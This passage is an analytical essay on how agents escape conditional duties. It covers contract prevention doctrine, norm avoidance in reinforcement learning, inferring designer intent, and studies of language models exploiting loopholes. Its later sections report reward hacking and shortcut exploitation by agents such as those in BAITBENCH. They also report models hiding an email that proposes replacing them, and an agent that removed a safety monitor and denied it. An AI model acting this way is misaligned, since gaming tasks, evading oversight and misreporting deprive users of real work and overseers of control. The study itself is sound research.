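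A program that checked these events against G(timely closing → F payment) would find no violation. The trial judge also ruled for the company and called the commission "clearly avoidable". The appeal court reversed this decision because every contract includes a duty of good faith, so the company had a duty not to deliberately avoid a timely closing. It sent the case back for trial because the facts were in dispute. Williams had testified that he would have closed in July if anyone had contacted him. The company would still owe nothing if the sale would have missed the deadline anyway.

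The doctrine doesn't apply if the contract expressly or implicitly permits the act that prevents the condition, or if the other party accepted the risk, as Justice Kelsey (2017) explains for the Supreme Court of Virginia in *Rastek Construction & Development Corporation v. General Land Commercial Real Estate Company*. In that case, a seller had promised a broker a commission "if and only if closing occurs". On the eve of a foreclosure, the buyer's draft accounts required the seller to bring over $900,000 to the closing. The seller disputed the figure and couldn't close, and the court held that it owed the broker nothing. Kelsey contrasts this with a 1945 case in which a seller still had to pay the commission after releasing the original buyer and selling to another at a higher price, under a new contract that left out the commission.

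Insurance shows why the law needs such an exception. An insurer that promises to pay if a customer's house burns down may also offer to replace the customer's faulty wiring. The repairs make its duty to pay less likely to arise, and the customer is grateful for them. The insurer and Williams share the same responsibility and motive, since each prevented a trigger on purpose to save money, but they differ in what the other party wanted from the agreement. A New York court made a similar point in *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC*, holding that the doctrine applies only when it is consistent with the parties' intent.

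The law also treats obstruction differently from a failure to help. Kelsey quotes an older New York decision under which a seller may remain "passive and neutral" towards the broker's condition. By this standard, a robot that parks across the conveyor belt has prevented pickups, but one that stands still in a corner arguably has not.

Courts disagree about how much causation to require, which is the legal version of choosing a reference policy. According to a comment on section 245, the breach need only contribute materially to the condition's failure, and the party in breach must prove that the condition would have failed anyway. Kelsey rejects this and leaves the burden of proof on the party that claims the breach.

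Courts must also decide how much the preventing party should pay. Schneider's *Chancery Court Applies Conditional Probability to Calculate Damages in Earnout Dispute* describes a Delaware case about the drug company Alexion, which had bought a smaller company and promised its former owners up to $800 million as an antibody passed eight milestones. The contract forbade any act whose primary purpose was to avoid a milestone. Alexion dropped the antibody, and the court found that it had not made the efforts it had promised. In 2025 the court estimated the probability that each of the seven missed milestones would have been achieved and awarded about $181 million. It refused to treat all seven as achieved because some would probably have failed anyway.

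A designer could copy this approach by penalizing a robot for reducing the probability that a parcel arrives. If a parcel had a 30% chance of arriving and the robot blocked the belt, the robot would lose 30% of the parcel's value. That would remove the gain from blocking the belt, but the designer would first have to decide that the robot wasn't free to block it.

Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Refuses to Enforce Earn-Out Condition Allegedly Frustrated by Buyer* (2026) describes a dispute over a software company's purchase of a business. The company had agreed to pay the former owners $2.3 million if a certain customer paid an invoice by 31 March 2025. The former owners allege that the company made no effort to collect the money and told the customer that the invoice could be cancelled. In February 2026 the court allowed their claim to proceed.

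### Making an exception true

An agent using antecedent avoidance keeps a trigger false, while one using norm avoidance makes an exception true and then does what the rule would otherwise forbid. Both methods leave the agent without a duty. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an agent that follows a rule's wording but gets around its purpose, without directly violating the rule. Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (March 2026), gives the definitions and tests in detail.

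The two kinds of avoidance are closely related. "Don't drive on the pavement unless the road is blocked" can be written as G(road clear → not on pavement), and an agent that blocks the road makes the "if" part false. In practice, they differ because this duty holds by default, so the agent usually has to act to escape it, whereas a parcel robot can escape its duty by standing still.

One example in the thesis comes from the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player's character moves through a maze, eats pellets and meets ghosts. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost right next to it, which it may eat in self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns extra points, the agent gains by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them, although the exception was meant for emergencies.

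People also avoid obligations this way. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly, it seems, because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Alcaraz thinks lawmakers can't do much about this, because people can misstate their reasons and a ban would also stop genuine dog lovers. He holds artificial agents to a higher standard because they have no right to adopt a dog, so a designer can require their behaviour to be ideal, not merely permissible.

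The background is deontic logic, the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In the 1990s, Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot discussed a holiday cottage with two rules. There must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be white. Someone who builds a white fence obeys the second rule but still breaks the first. An exception would instead cancel the first rule, so an agent that can bring about the exception can have its fence without committing a violation. Later work in the field examined which facts an agent controls, and the new definitions depend on that question.

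### When the agent is responsible

The thesis separates doing what a rule forbids from violating it. Let C be −1 if the agent does what the rule forbids and 0 otherwise. Let D be −1 if an exception has cancelled the rule and 0 otherwise. The violation score is then

V = min(0, C − D)

which is −1 only if the agent does the forbidden thing while the rule is in force. An agent that first cancels the rule has C = −1 and D = −1, so V = 0.

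Norm avoidance is doing the forbidden thing under a cancelled rule without a good excuse. The definition offers two excuses:

- Something other than the agent cancelled the rule, and the agent had no way to reach its goal while complying.
- The agent cancelled the rule on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the rule in force.

As worded, the definition demands both excuses at once. The surrounding explanation and the test cases make sense only if either one is enough.

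An agent is responsible for cancelling a rule if it chose an action when another available action had a lower chance of leading to cancellation. Suppose a tram must obey the speed limit unless it is late. Leaving a stop promptly gives it a 5% chance of becoming late, and waiting for more passengers gives it a 90% chance. A tram that waits is responsible if it then becomes late. If a power cut makes it late whatever it does, it is not responsible, because no other action had a lower chance of making it late.

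This standard is strict because it compares the agent's conduct at every step with the most protective action available and counts any difference. If helping a wheelchair user to board raises the chance of lateness from 5% to 6%, the tram is responsible for a later delay, just as it would be if it had dawdled for profit. The law requires that the prevention be wrongful, but this definition doesn't, so the excuse about goals has to exclude prevention that isn't wrongful.

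The agent needs more than an estimate of future reward to apply the definition. Alcaraz uses Q-learning, the method Bacchiani's FrozenLake agents use, and gives each agent several tables of estimates. One table is for future violations and another is for the chance of cancellation. A third covers cases in which the agent does the forbidden thing after being responsible for cancelling the rule. Some agents also estimate how many goals they will reach and how often they will, for any reason, do what a rule forbids.

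The agent then chooses as a dictionary orders words. It keeps the actions that are best on the first criterion, uses the second to decide among those, and so on. No amount of reward can compensate for a worse score on an earlier criterion. The thesis compares three methods:

| Method | Criteria, in order |
|---|---|
| Lex | violations; self-cancelled breaches; reward |
| Lex-C | violations; self-cancelled breaches; goals reached; all breaches, cancelled or not; reward |
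| Lex-O | the same as Lex-C, but a self-cancelled breach doesn't count if the agent cancelled the rule on a good route to another goal |

### The tram and five other cases

In one test case, a tram can stay at the stop forever, leave on time, or wait for more passengers and then speed to make up the delay. It reaches its destination on time with either of the last two options. Suppose leaving on time earns 10 points and waiting then speeding earns 12.

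| Option | Violations | Self-cancelled breaches | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave on time | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, then speed | 0 | −1 | 12 |

An ordinary learner waits and speeds because 12 is the highest reward. A large fine for speeding violations would not change this, since a late tram is allowed to speed. For Lex, the options tie on the first criterion. The second rules out waiting, because the tram caused its own lateness. Lex then compares the rewards of the two remaining options and leaves on time.

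The thesis reports six such cases, in which every action has a certain outcome:

| Case | Correct behaviour according to the thesis | Highest reward | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no detour | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Road blocked, longer detour | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Home may buy grid power only if it took too little from a shared pool | Take the full share and buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
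| The same, but giving power to neighbours is also a goal | Give some away, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| Tram could make itself late | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is also a goal | Wait, keep to the limit, shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

The highest-reward policy is correct in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. But the gap between one and six overstates how well the methods deal with avoidance. In three of its five failures, the highest-reward policy breaks a rule that is still in force, as one would expect of an agent that ignores rules. A fairer comparison, which the six cases don't include, would be with an agent that puts obeying rules ahead of reward but ignores responsibility.

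Alcaraz also decided which behaviour was correct. He acknowledges that someone might object to the home that gives power to its neighbours and then buys more from the grid. By that person's standard, Lex-C would be correct in all six cases and Lex-O would not, so the ranking of the two best methods depends on how one household is judged.

The worlds are also deterministic and tiny, with no route in the results passing through more than four states, so the agent can learn exactly which actions cancel a rule. A tram in a city would have to estimate small differences in the probability of delay, and the definition depends on those differences, however small.

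More fundamentally, Lex-C and Lex-O need the designer to label the goals. Waiting for extra passengers is the same physical act in both tram cases. In the first, the passengers only bring in more reward, so waiting doesn't justify speeding later. In the second, serving them is a labelled goal, so Lex-O would let the tram speed if it had no compliant way to make up the time, just as Lex-O lets the generous household buy power. The algorithm applies the designer's view of which reasons are legitimate but can't work out that view itself.

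The thesis leaves open the related problem of how to distinguish an exception to a duty from a duty outweighed by another. Suppose a car mounts the pavement to let a fire engine pass. The pavement rule may have an exception for this situation, or it may still apply but matter less than reaching the fire. The car behaves the same way in both cases. Alcaraz believes computation alone can't easily settle which is true, at least without more expert knowledge than his methods use.

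He also notes that agents might cancel rules for each other. If two trams each blocked the other's track for a few minutes, both would be late because of an outside cause, so both could speed.

### Penalties for violations

Some of the same researchers had already met vacuous satisfaction in another form. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal logic formulas, each of which earns the agent an extra reward when satisfied. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found that restraining bolts go wrong with conditional rules, because the agent earns the reward at every step while the trigger is false. Their agents went round in circles to make their runs last longer.

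In their worked example, a merchant earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for each resource it brings to market, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. One rule forbids taking wood from trees. No reward for compliance works in this example, because it would have to be above 103 points to stop the merchant from taking the wood, but below 60 to stop it from staying among bandits, far from any tree, and collecting that reward instead of going to market.

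Their solution, the normative restraining bolt, gives no reward for compliance and subtracts points for violations. The agent then earns nothing from an untriggered rule, so it has no reason to linger. It still has an incentive to avoid obligations, because it escapes the penalty if it prevents the trigger or cancels the rule. The version in AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) ranks the rules and calculates penalties that make violations as rare as possible. That doesn't remove the incentive either, since norm avoidance involves no violation.

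Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, address one kind of inaction, in which a self-driving car never leaves the garage because avoiding collisions has absolute priority. They choose penalties using a score that lets a large improvement on a less important aim outweigh a slight loss on a more important one. This gets the car out of the garage, but it doesn't address an agent that creates its own exceptions. They don't discuss norm avoidance, although Neufeld co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. Their experiments couldn't have revealed it, because the only exception, which lets Pac-Man eat blue ghosts, always applies, and the agent doesn't need to do anything to bring it about.

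One of their results may involve another kind of avoidance. In this experiment, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but a higher-priority rule requires it to eat one before its score reaches 100. With one of two learning algorithms, the agents broke the higher rule in 41% of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game. In about half of the games, then, they neither ate a ghost nor broke the higher rule, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. Their average score was 44. They may have learned to keep the deadline from arriving, or ghosts may have caught them early. The averages fit either explanation. With the other algorithm, the agents ate about one ghost per game and broke the higher rule in only 4% of games.

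### Would the definition blame an agent for preventing a fire?

Alcaraz designed his definition for exceptions and did not test it on hazard triggers or service triggers. Under a literal reading, a robot that clears away oily rags is not to blame. The rule "if there is a fire, evacuate the building" never came into force, so nothing cancelled it, and the robot did nothing forbidden. But the idle parcel robot is also blameless under this reading, because no exception cancelled its duty to deliver.

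We could extend the definition by treating the missing trigger as an exception, so that the rule becomes "evacuate the building, unless there is no fire". The idle parcel robot is now responsible, as it should be, because it could have picked up a parcel and didn't. But the robot that clears away rags is also responsible, because it made the exception more likely and then evacuated nobody. Even a robot that leaves everything alone is responsible, because the action least likely to bring about the exception is to light a fire. If evacuations never fail, Lex would prefer a robot that starts a fire and evacuates the building to one that prevents the fire.

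The first criterion, violations, favours preventing fires if evacuations sometimes fail. For the same reason, it favours standing still for a parcel robot that sometimes loses parcels.

The problem also arises with ordinary exceptions. For example, the rule against driving has an exception for people with a licence. Someone who takes lessons and passes the test in order to drive to work has deliberately brought about the exception, and could have complied by taking the bus instead. The definition classifies this as norm avoidance, even though the rule is meant to encourage it.

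Lex-O could excuse the learner driver if the designer labelled "get a licence" as a goal, and the robot with the rags if the designer labelled "no fire" as one. But it would also excuse the idle parcel robot if someone labelled "no pickups" as a goal.

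## What must be known about the designer's intent

Alcaraz's best method works only if the designer has labelled the right goals. A simple argument shows that no test can always tell from a robot's behaviour alone whether it is gaming its rule.

### The same formula in two worlds

Suppose a robot in a simplified warehouse can either pick up a parcel or leave it on the shelf. If it picks up the parcel, it has a 0.95 probability of delivering it. Another robot, in a simplified office, can either leave oily rags beside a heater or clear them away. If it leaves them, a fire starts, and the robot then has a 0.95 probability of evacuating everyone.

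1. Each designer writes G(trigger → F response).
2. Apart from the names, the two worlds have the same states, the same actions and the same probabilities of what happens after each action.
3. Each robot learns to keep the trigger from occurring, because that satisfies the formula with probability 1 instead of 0.95. The two policies are therefore the same too.
4. A test that uses only the formula, the probabilities and the policy has the same inputs in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict.
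5. The office owner approves of the robot's behaviour, and the warehouse owner objects to it.
6. The test is therefore wrong about at least one of the two robots.

More data or faster computers wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes complete information about the world and the policy. Randomizing the test wouldn't help either. If it returns "gaming" with probability *x*, it is correct for the parcel robot with probability *x* and for the office robot with probability 1 − *x*, so its average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as a coin flip.

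The argument applies to the strengthening test, to Bacchiani's vacuity score and environmental floor, and to antecedent avoidance measured against random action. It doesn't apply to a comparison with a competent human operator, but only because the operator knows what a warehouse is for.

The words "fire" and "parcel" usually show whether the robot should prevent the event, but only because they carry information about what designers want. If we rename *fire* as *p17*, a model checker returns the same result, but a person who sees only *p17* can no longer tell whether the robot should prevent it. Even the word "fire" is only good evidence of what the designer wants, since a robot that removed everything flammable from a fire brigade's training ground would prevent the fires needed for practice.

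Another objection is that real fires and real parcels differ in structure. Fires spread and destroy things, so a more sophisticated test might classify a trigger as a hazard if it leaves the agent with fewer options. Such a test could often be right, but it relies on the assumption that designers dislike losing options, and it would give the wrong answer for a robot that runs an incinerator.

### Three values and a threshold

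How much does the test need to know? In simple cases, three numbers are enough. Let *a* be the value to the designer of a trigger that gets its response, *b* the value of one that doesn't, and *n* the value of no trigger at all. Assume that *a* is greater than *b*, and that the robot responds successfully with probability *p*. Triggering is then worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, which is at least *n* when

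p ≥ (n − b)/(a − b)

Here are two designers with invented values, alongside the values that a learner in effect adopts when it maximises satisfaction probability:

| | a | b | n | Threshold | Value of triggering at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel designer | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Fire designer | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.235 |
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

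The parcel designer wants a pickup whenever the robot has at least a 60% chance of delivering. The fire designer's threshold is above 1, which no probability can reach, so the robot should never let a fire start, however good it is at evacuations.

Satisfaction probability has *a* = *n* = 1 and *b* = 0 because a run counts as a full success whether the robot responded or the trigger never occurred. Its threshold is 1, so triggering is never better than prevention and is equally good only if the response is certain. In the warehouse, the parcel designer loses 0.70 (0.90 − 0.20) for every parcel left on the shelf. In the office, satisfaction probability gives the right behaviour as long as evacuations sometimes fail.

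The threshold stays the same if we add a constant to all three values or multiply them by a positive number. We can therefore set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, which makes the threshold equal to *n*. The designer then has to supply only *n* for each trigger, which is how good "never triggered" is on a scale from 0 for an unanswered trigger to 1 for an answered one.

The threshold is above 1 for a hazard trigger and below 1 for a service trigger, where it can be negative. Edgington's competition entrant, for example, wants to win even if nobody will tell Fred. In that case *a*, *b* and *n* were 100, 90 and 0, which gives a threshold of −9.

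For service triggers with a threshold between 0 and 1, the designer's ranking of the three outcomes isn't enough to determine the right behaviour, which also depends on the robot's skill. The parcel designer would want the robot to take the awkward parcels as well as the small boxes, since a 70% chance of delivery is above the threshold. But the designer would want it to refuse a fragile parcel with a 50% chance of arriving intact, because picking it up is worth 0 on average and refusing it is worth 0.2.

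### When the means of prevention matter

These calculations treat all runs without a trigger as equally good. That fails as soon as the designer cares how the agent prevented the trigger. Suppose that the trigger is now a smoke alarm, that the alarm detects every fire, and that the chance of a fire this year is 10%. A robot can leave everything alone, clear away rags and so cut the chance to 1%, or cover the alarm so that it never sounds. If the alarm stays silent during a fire, nobody evacuates. With the fire designer's values, the options compare as follows:

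| Robot's behaviour | Value if every silent alarm counts as 1 | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Clears away rags | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Covers the alarm | 1 | 0.80 |

Covering the alarm ranks best in the middle column and worst in the last. The designer can correct this by attaching the three values to fires instead of alarms, if fires can be detected in a way the robot can't affect. But the robot that locks everyone out of the office still gets the full value of 1, unless the designer adds a value for an office that people can use.

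*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. The values *a*, *b* and *n* define such a reward with only three outcomes. A more detailed description of the outcome, such as "no fire, alarm uncovered, office open", lets the reward depend on some of the means as well. But there is no natural point to stop adding detail, and the paper assumes that the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

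Signal triggers are the hardest to fit into this scheme. A month with four complaints may be excellent or terrible for the shop manager, depending on whether the agent kept complaints down by checking the orders or by hiding the complaint form, so no single value of *n* is right. Some means of preventing the request may not show in the outcome. An operator might leave the stop button alone because the robot worked well, or because the robot flattered the operator all day while doing the same work.

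### Learning the missing values

The easiest remedy is for the designer to state the missing value. "Pick up any parcel that you have at least a 60% chance of delivering" gives the parcel designer's threshold, which a reader of "Deliver every parcel you pick up" would have to infer from general knowledge of warehouses. But an explicit statement covers only what its author thought of. For example, "prevent fires" shows that *n* is high but doesn't specify how to prevent them.

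The task reward, which the agent receives for things outside the formula, is another source of information about intent. If the designer rewards each delivery and gives nothing for an idle day, an answered trigger is evidently worth more than no trigger. Intent is harder to infer when the reward is the same with or without the trigger, as it was for the maintenance warning in Bacchiani's taxis. The designer may have been indifferent, may have expected the formula to deal with the warning, or may have forgotten about it. A learner that interprets equal rewards as indifference sets *a* equal to *n*, the assumption that produced the idle parcel robot.

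Demonstrations can reveal values that nobody has written down. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, similarly infer temporal logic formulas from an agent's behaviour in a Markov decision process. They want to combine the readability of formulas with inverse reinforcement learning's ability to generalise to new situations.

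How much we can learn from a demonstration depends on the choices it contains. If an expert picks up a parcel with a 70% chance of success and leaves one with a 50% chance on the shelf, the threshold for picking up a parcel is probably between 50% and 70%. These must be the expert's own chances of success, because a clumsy expert might refuse a parcel that the designer would want a skilful robot to carry.

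A demonstration in which the trigger never occurs reveals much less. A year without fires in an office fits "if there is a fire, evacuate", but it also fits "if there is a fire, water the plants" and "there is never a fire". A learner that prefers short formulas might choose the last. That would be harmless in an office, but the same learner would conclude from a quiet week at the warehouse that robots must never pick up parcels.

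The absence of a fire is also weak evidence that the expert was trying to prevent one. Suppose the yearly chance of a fire is 1% if the expert works to prevent fires and 10% otherwise, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. After one year without a fire, the probability that the expert was preventing fires rises only from 50% to 52%. After ten such years it is 72%. Seeing the expert spend an hour a week clearing away rags would be much stronger evidence, although an expert who likes a tidy office might do the same.

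Norm inference has the same problem when the condition that triggers an obligation never occurs. Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn their community's obligations by watching others, but an agent that had only seen a clean river would have no example of anyone cleaning it. Designers can't always supply the missing demonstrations, because some conditions, such as an office fire, are too dangerous to create just to show a robot how to respond.

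### What the choice of formula reveals

A different approach treats the written specification as evidence about what its author wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem as inferring the true reward from the written reward, the environment the designer had in mind, and the set of rewards the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the key assumption that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what they truly want. A robot that later meets something new should therefore not take the written reward literally.

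Applied to response formulas, the method gives a surprising result. Suppose the robot knows that its designer has either the parcel designer's values or the fire designer's, with even odds, and that the designer chose between the response formula and a reward for each answered trigger. Suppose also that the chance of choosing a specification is proportional to e^(5v), where *v* is the true value of the behaviour it produces and 5 measures how carefully designers choose. If the robot could avoid the trigger in training, the possibilities are:

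| | Value if the designer writes the formula (robot avoids trigger) | Value if the designer rewards responses (robot triggers) | Chance of choosing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel designer | 0.2 | 0.90 | 3% |
| Fire designer | 1 | 0.235 | 98% |

A robot given the formula should then be 97% sure that its designer wants prevention. But if triggers occurred in training regardless of what the robot did, both specifications would have produced the same behaviour, and the odds would stay even. The formula is evidence about *n* only if its author knew that the robot could avoid the trigger.

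A careless author doesn't know whether the formula should permit idleness. A warehouse owner who never imagined an idle robot may write the formula with the daily flow of parcels in mind. If the robot assumes that the owner considered idleness and accepted it, it will stand still, with high confidence that this is acceptable.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a partial remedy. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one estimate of the true reward, assuming that each written reward leads to success in its own environment. This helps if at least one environment lets the robot avoid the trigger, because the designer would see the robot standing still there and have to write a better reward. If in every environment parcels end up in the gripper whatever the robot does, the written rewards give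 no information about *n*, however many there are.

A robot may still be uncertain about the designer's intent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should avoid states where its estimates of the reward vary widely. This is sensible when the robot can walk around strange terrain, but it doesn't help a robot that doesn't know whether its trigger is more like a parcel or a fire, because avoiding the trigger is as risky as causing it. Triggering is worth 0.90 and not triggering 0.2 if the designer sees the trigger as a parcel, while the values are 0.235 and 1 if the designer sees it as a fire.

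### Asking

The robot could instead ask the user. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that start with inverse reward design and then ask the user about the states where the reward is most uncertain.

The robot can distinguish the two designers by asking, "Would you rather have the trigger occur and get a response, or not occur at all?" It would learn nothing about *n* by asking "Should I respond whenever the trigger occurs?", because both would say yes. If the designer prefers a trigger with a response to no trigger, and regards an unanswered trigger as the worst outcome, the threshold is between 0 and 1. The robot can then ask whether a 50% chance of success would be enough, and halve the remaining range with each further question. Five questions would locate the threshold to within about three percentage points.

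An agent that asks only about the trigger still won't learn which ways of preventing it the designer would accept. If it asks the shop manager, "Would you like fewer complaints?", the manager will probably say yes without thinking about the complaint form being hidden. The agent has to ask about hiding the form, which requires it to know that the manager might object.

Asking the owner a question can also trigger a conditional rule. For example, an agent can satisfy the rule "if the owner objects, stop" by never asking about anything the owner might object to. If the owner is away and doesn't answer, the silence is as ambiguous as a reward that doesn't cover the case.

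### Agents that read instructions

A language model starts with much of the information the formula lacks, because it was trained on a great deal of text about fires, parcels and people's opinions of them. OpenAI relies on this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version asks models to serve what people value and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions, because they now take more consequential actions and meet situations their instructions don't address.

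The word "ordinarily" allows for cases like the parcel rule, where following the words defeats their purpose. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The idle parcel robot makes the first mistake. An agent would make the second if it hid the form because it had decided that the manager would be happier without complaints.

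OpenAI's answer is mostly that a model should gather more evidence about intent and check with people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, and OpenAI has expanded its guidance on side effects. Mowshowitz adds that a model should check with people if it expects that they wouldn't endorse their own request on reflection, and that it shouldn't get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Together, these rules would exclude most of the bad ways to prevent a trigger. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Discouraging customers from complaining would be a difficult case, because it doesn't repair the problem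 or quite conceal it.

The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company says its models don't yet fully follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which is uncomfortably close to the behavior of the robot that covers the smoke alarm.

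### Knowing the intent and using the loophole anyway

If agents gamed requests only because they misunderstood the designer's intent, agents that understood it better would game less. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* by measuring what a model understands separately from what it does. They told a model to keep as many of its gold rings, pencils or other objects as it could, but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of the objects, a request the model could literally satisfy by giving away one. In a separate multiple-choice question, they asked the model whether the user wanted one object or more than one.

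All but the smallest models answered that question correctly every time. Even so, Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, whether it had ten objects or 10,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while the Qwen models and most others usually gave more than one. In a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the higher-scoring reading more often than any other model did, though far from always.

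The experiment shows that a model can understand the user and still look for loopholes. It doesn't show that models do this unprompted, because the instructions gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's, much as a learner's reward can conflict with its designer's wishes. The models tested are also old now.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on data-analysis tasks. Each agent had to write a program that makes predictions, and a flaw in the data let the agent raise the program's score without improving its predictions on new data. In one task, the same users appeared in the practice data and the test data, so the program could look up a user's past results instead of predicting them. The agents submitted solutions that exploited such flaws in 57.1% of runs.

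The basic instructions told the agents to get the best score, so they arguably did as they were told. In half the runs, Prasad and colleagues therefore added a rule that warned against these shortcuts. The rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used shortcuts slightly more often with the rule than without it.

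In six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that clearly exploited a shortcut contained signs that the agent was aware of it. But an agent can be aware of a shortcut without knowing that the user would object to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of those runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the solution anyway, which is much better evidence of a gap between understanding and behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports similar cases in games, where models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them.

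None of these shortcuts prevents a trigger, but two of the settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* come closer. In one, a customer service model must end each conversation by giving the customer a link for rating its performance. The experimenters compared how often the model left out the link for friendly customers and for furious ones. A model that withholds the link from furious customers prevents bad ratings much as the shop's agent prevents complaints by hiding the form. In the other, the model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore, and one message recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The experimenters measured how much more often the model hid this message than a similar one about replacing a different product.

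Both comparisons are well designed because they measure a change in behaviour against a matched case where the model has less to gain. Other factors could explain the lack of a link, though. The experiment cut off conversations after ten messages from the model, and an angry customer may be more likely to keep the conversation going until then. On average, models gamed these two settings less than several others, such as one where they could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales. Across all eight settings, telling a model not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming in every model except one that rarely gamed to begin with, but didn't eliminate it. A designer who hasn't thought of an exploit can't give that instruction.

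Some apparent failures come from ambiguous instructions rather than gaming. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents must follow a written policy, and finds seven tasks where the policy has more than one reasonable reading. In two of these tasks, agents took the phrase "changing or cancelling" as a condition for issuing a certificate and withheld it, while the answer key assumed the more lenient reading. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts across the two tasks. GPT-5's success rate was 32.4 percentage points lower on the ambiguous tasks than on the others, while two weaker models lost only about 5 points. These figures are rough because there are only seven ambiguous tasks, but the paper plausibly argues that a model did well if its usual way of resolving ambiguity happened to match a preference that the answer key's author had never stated.
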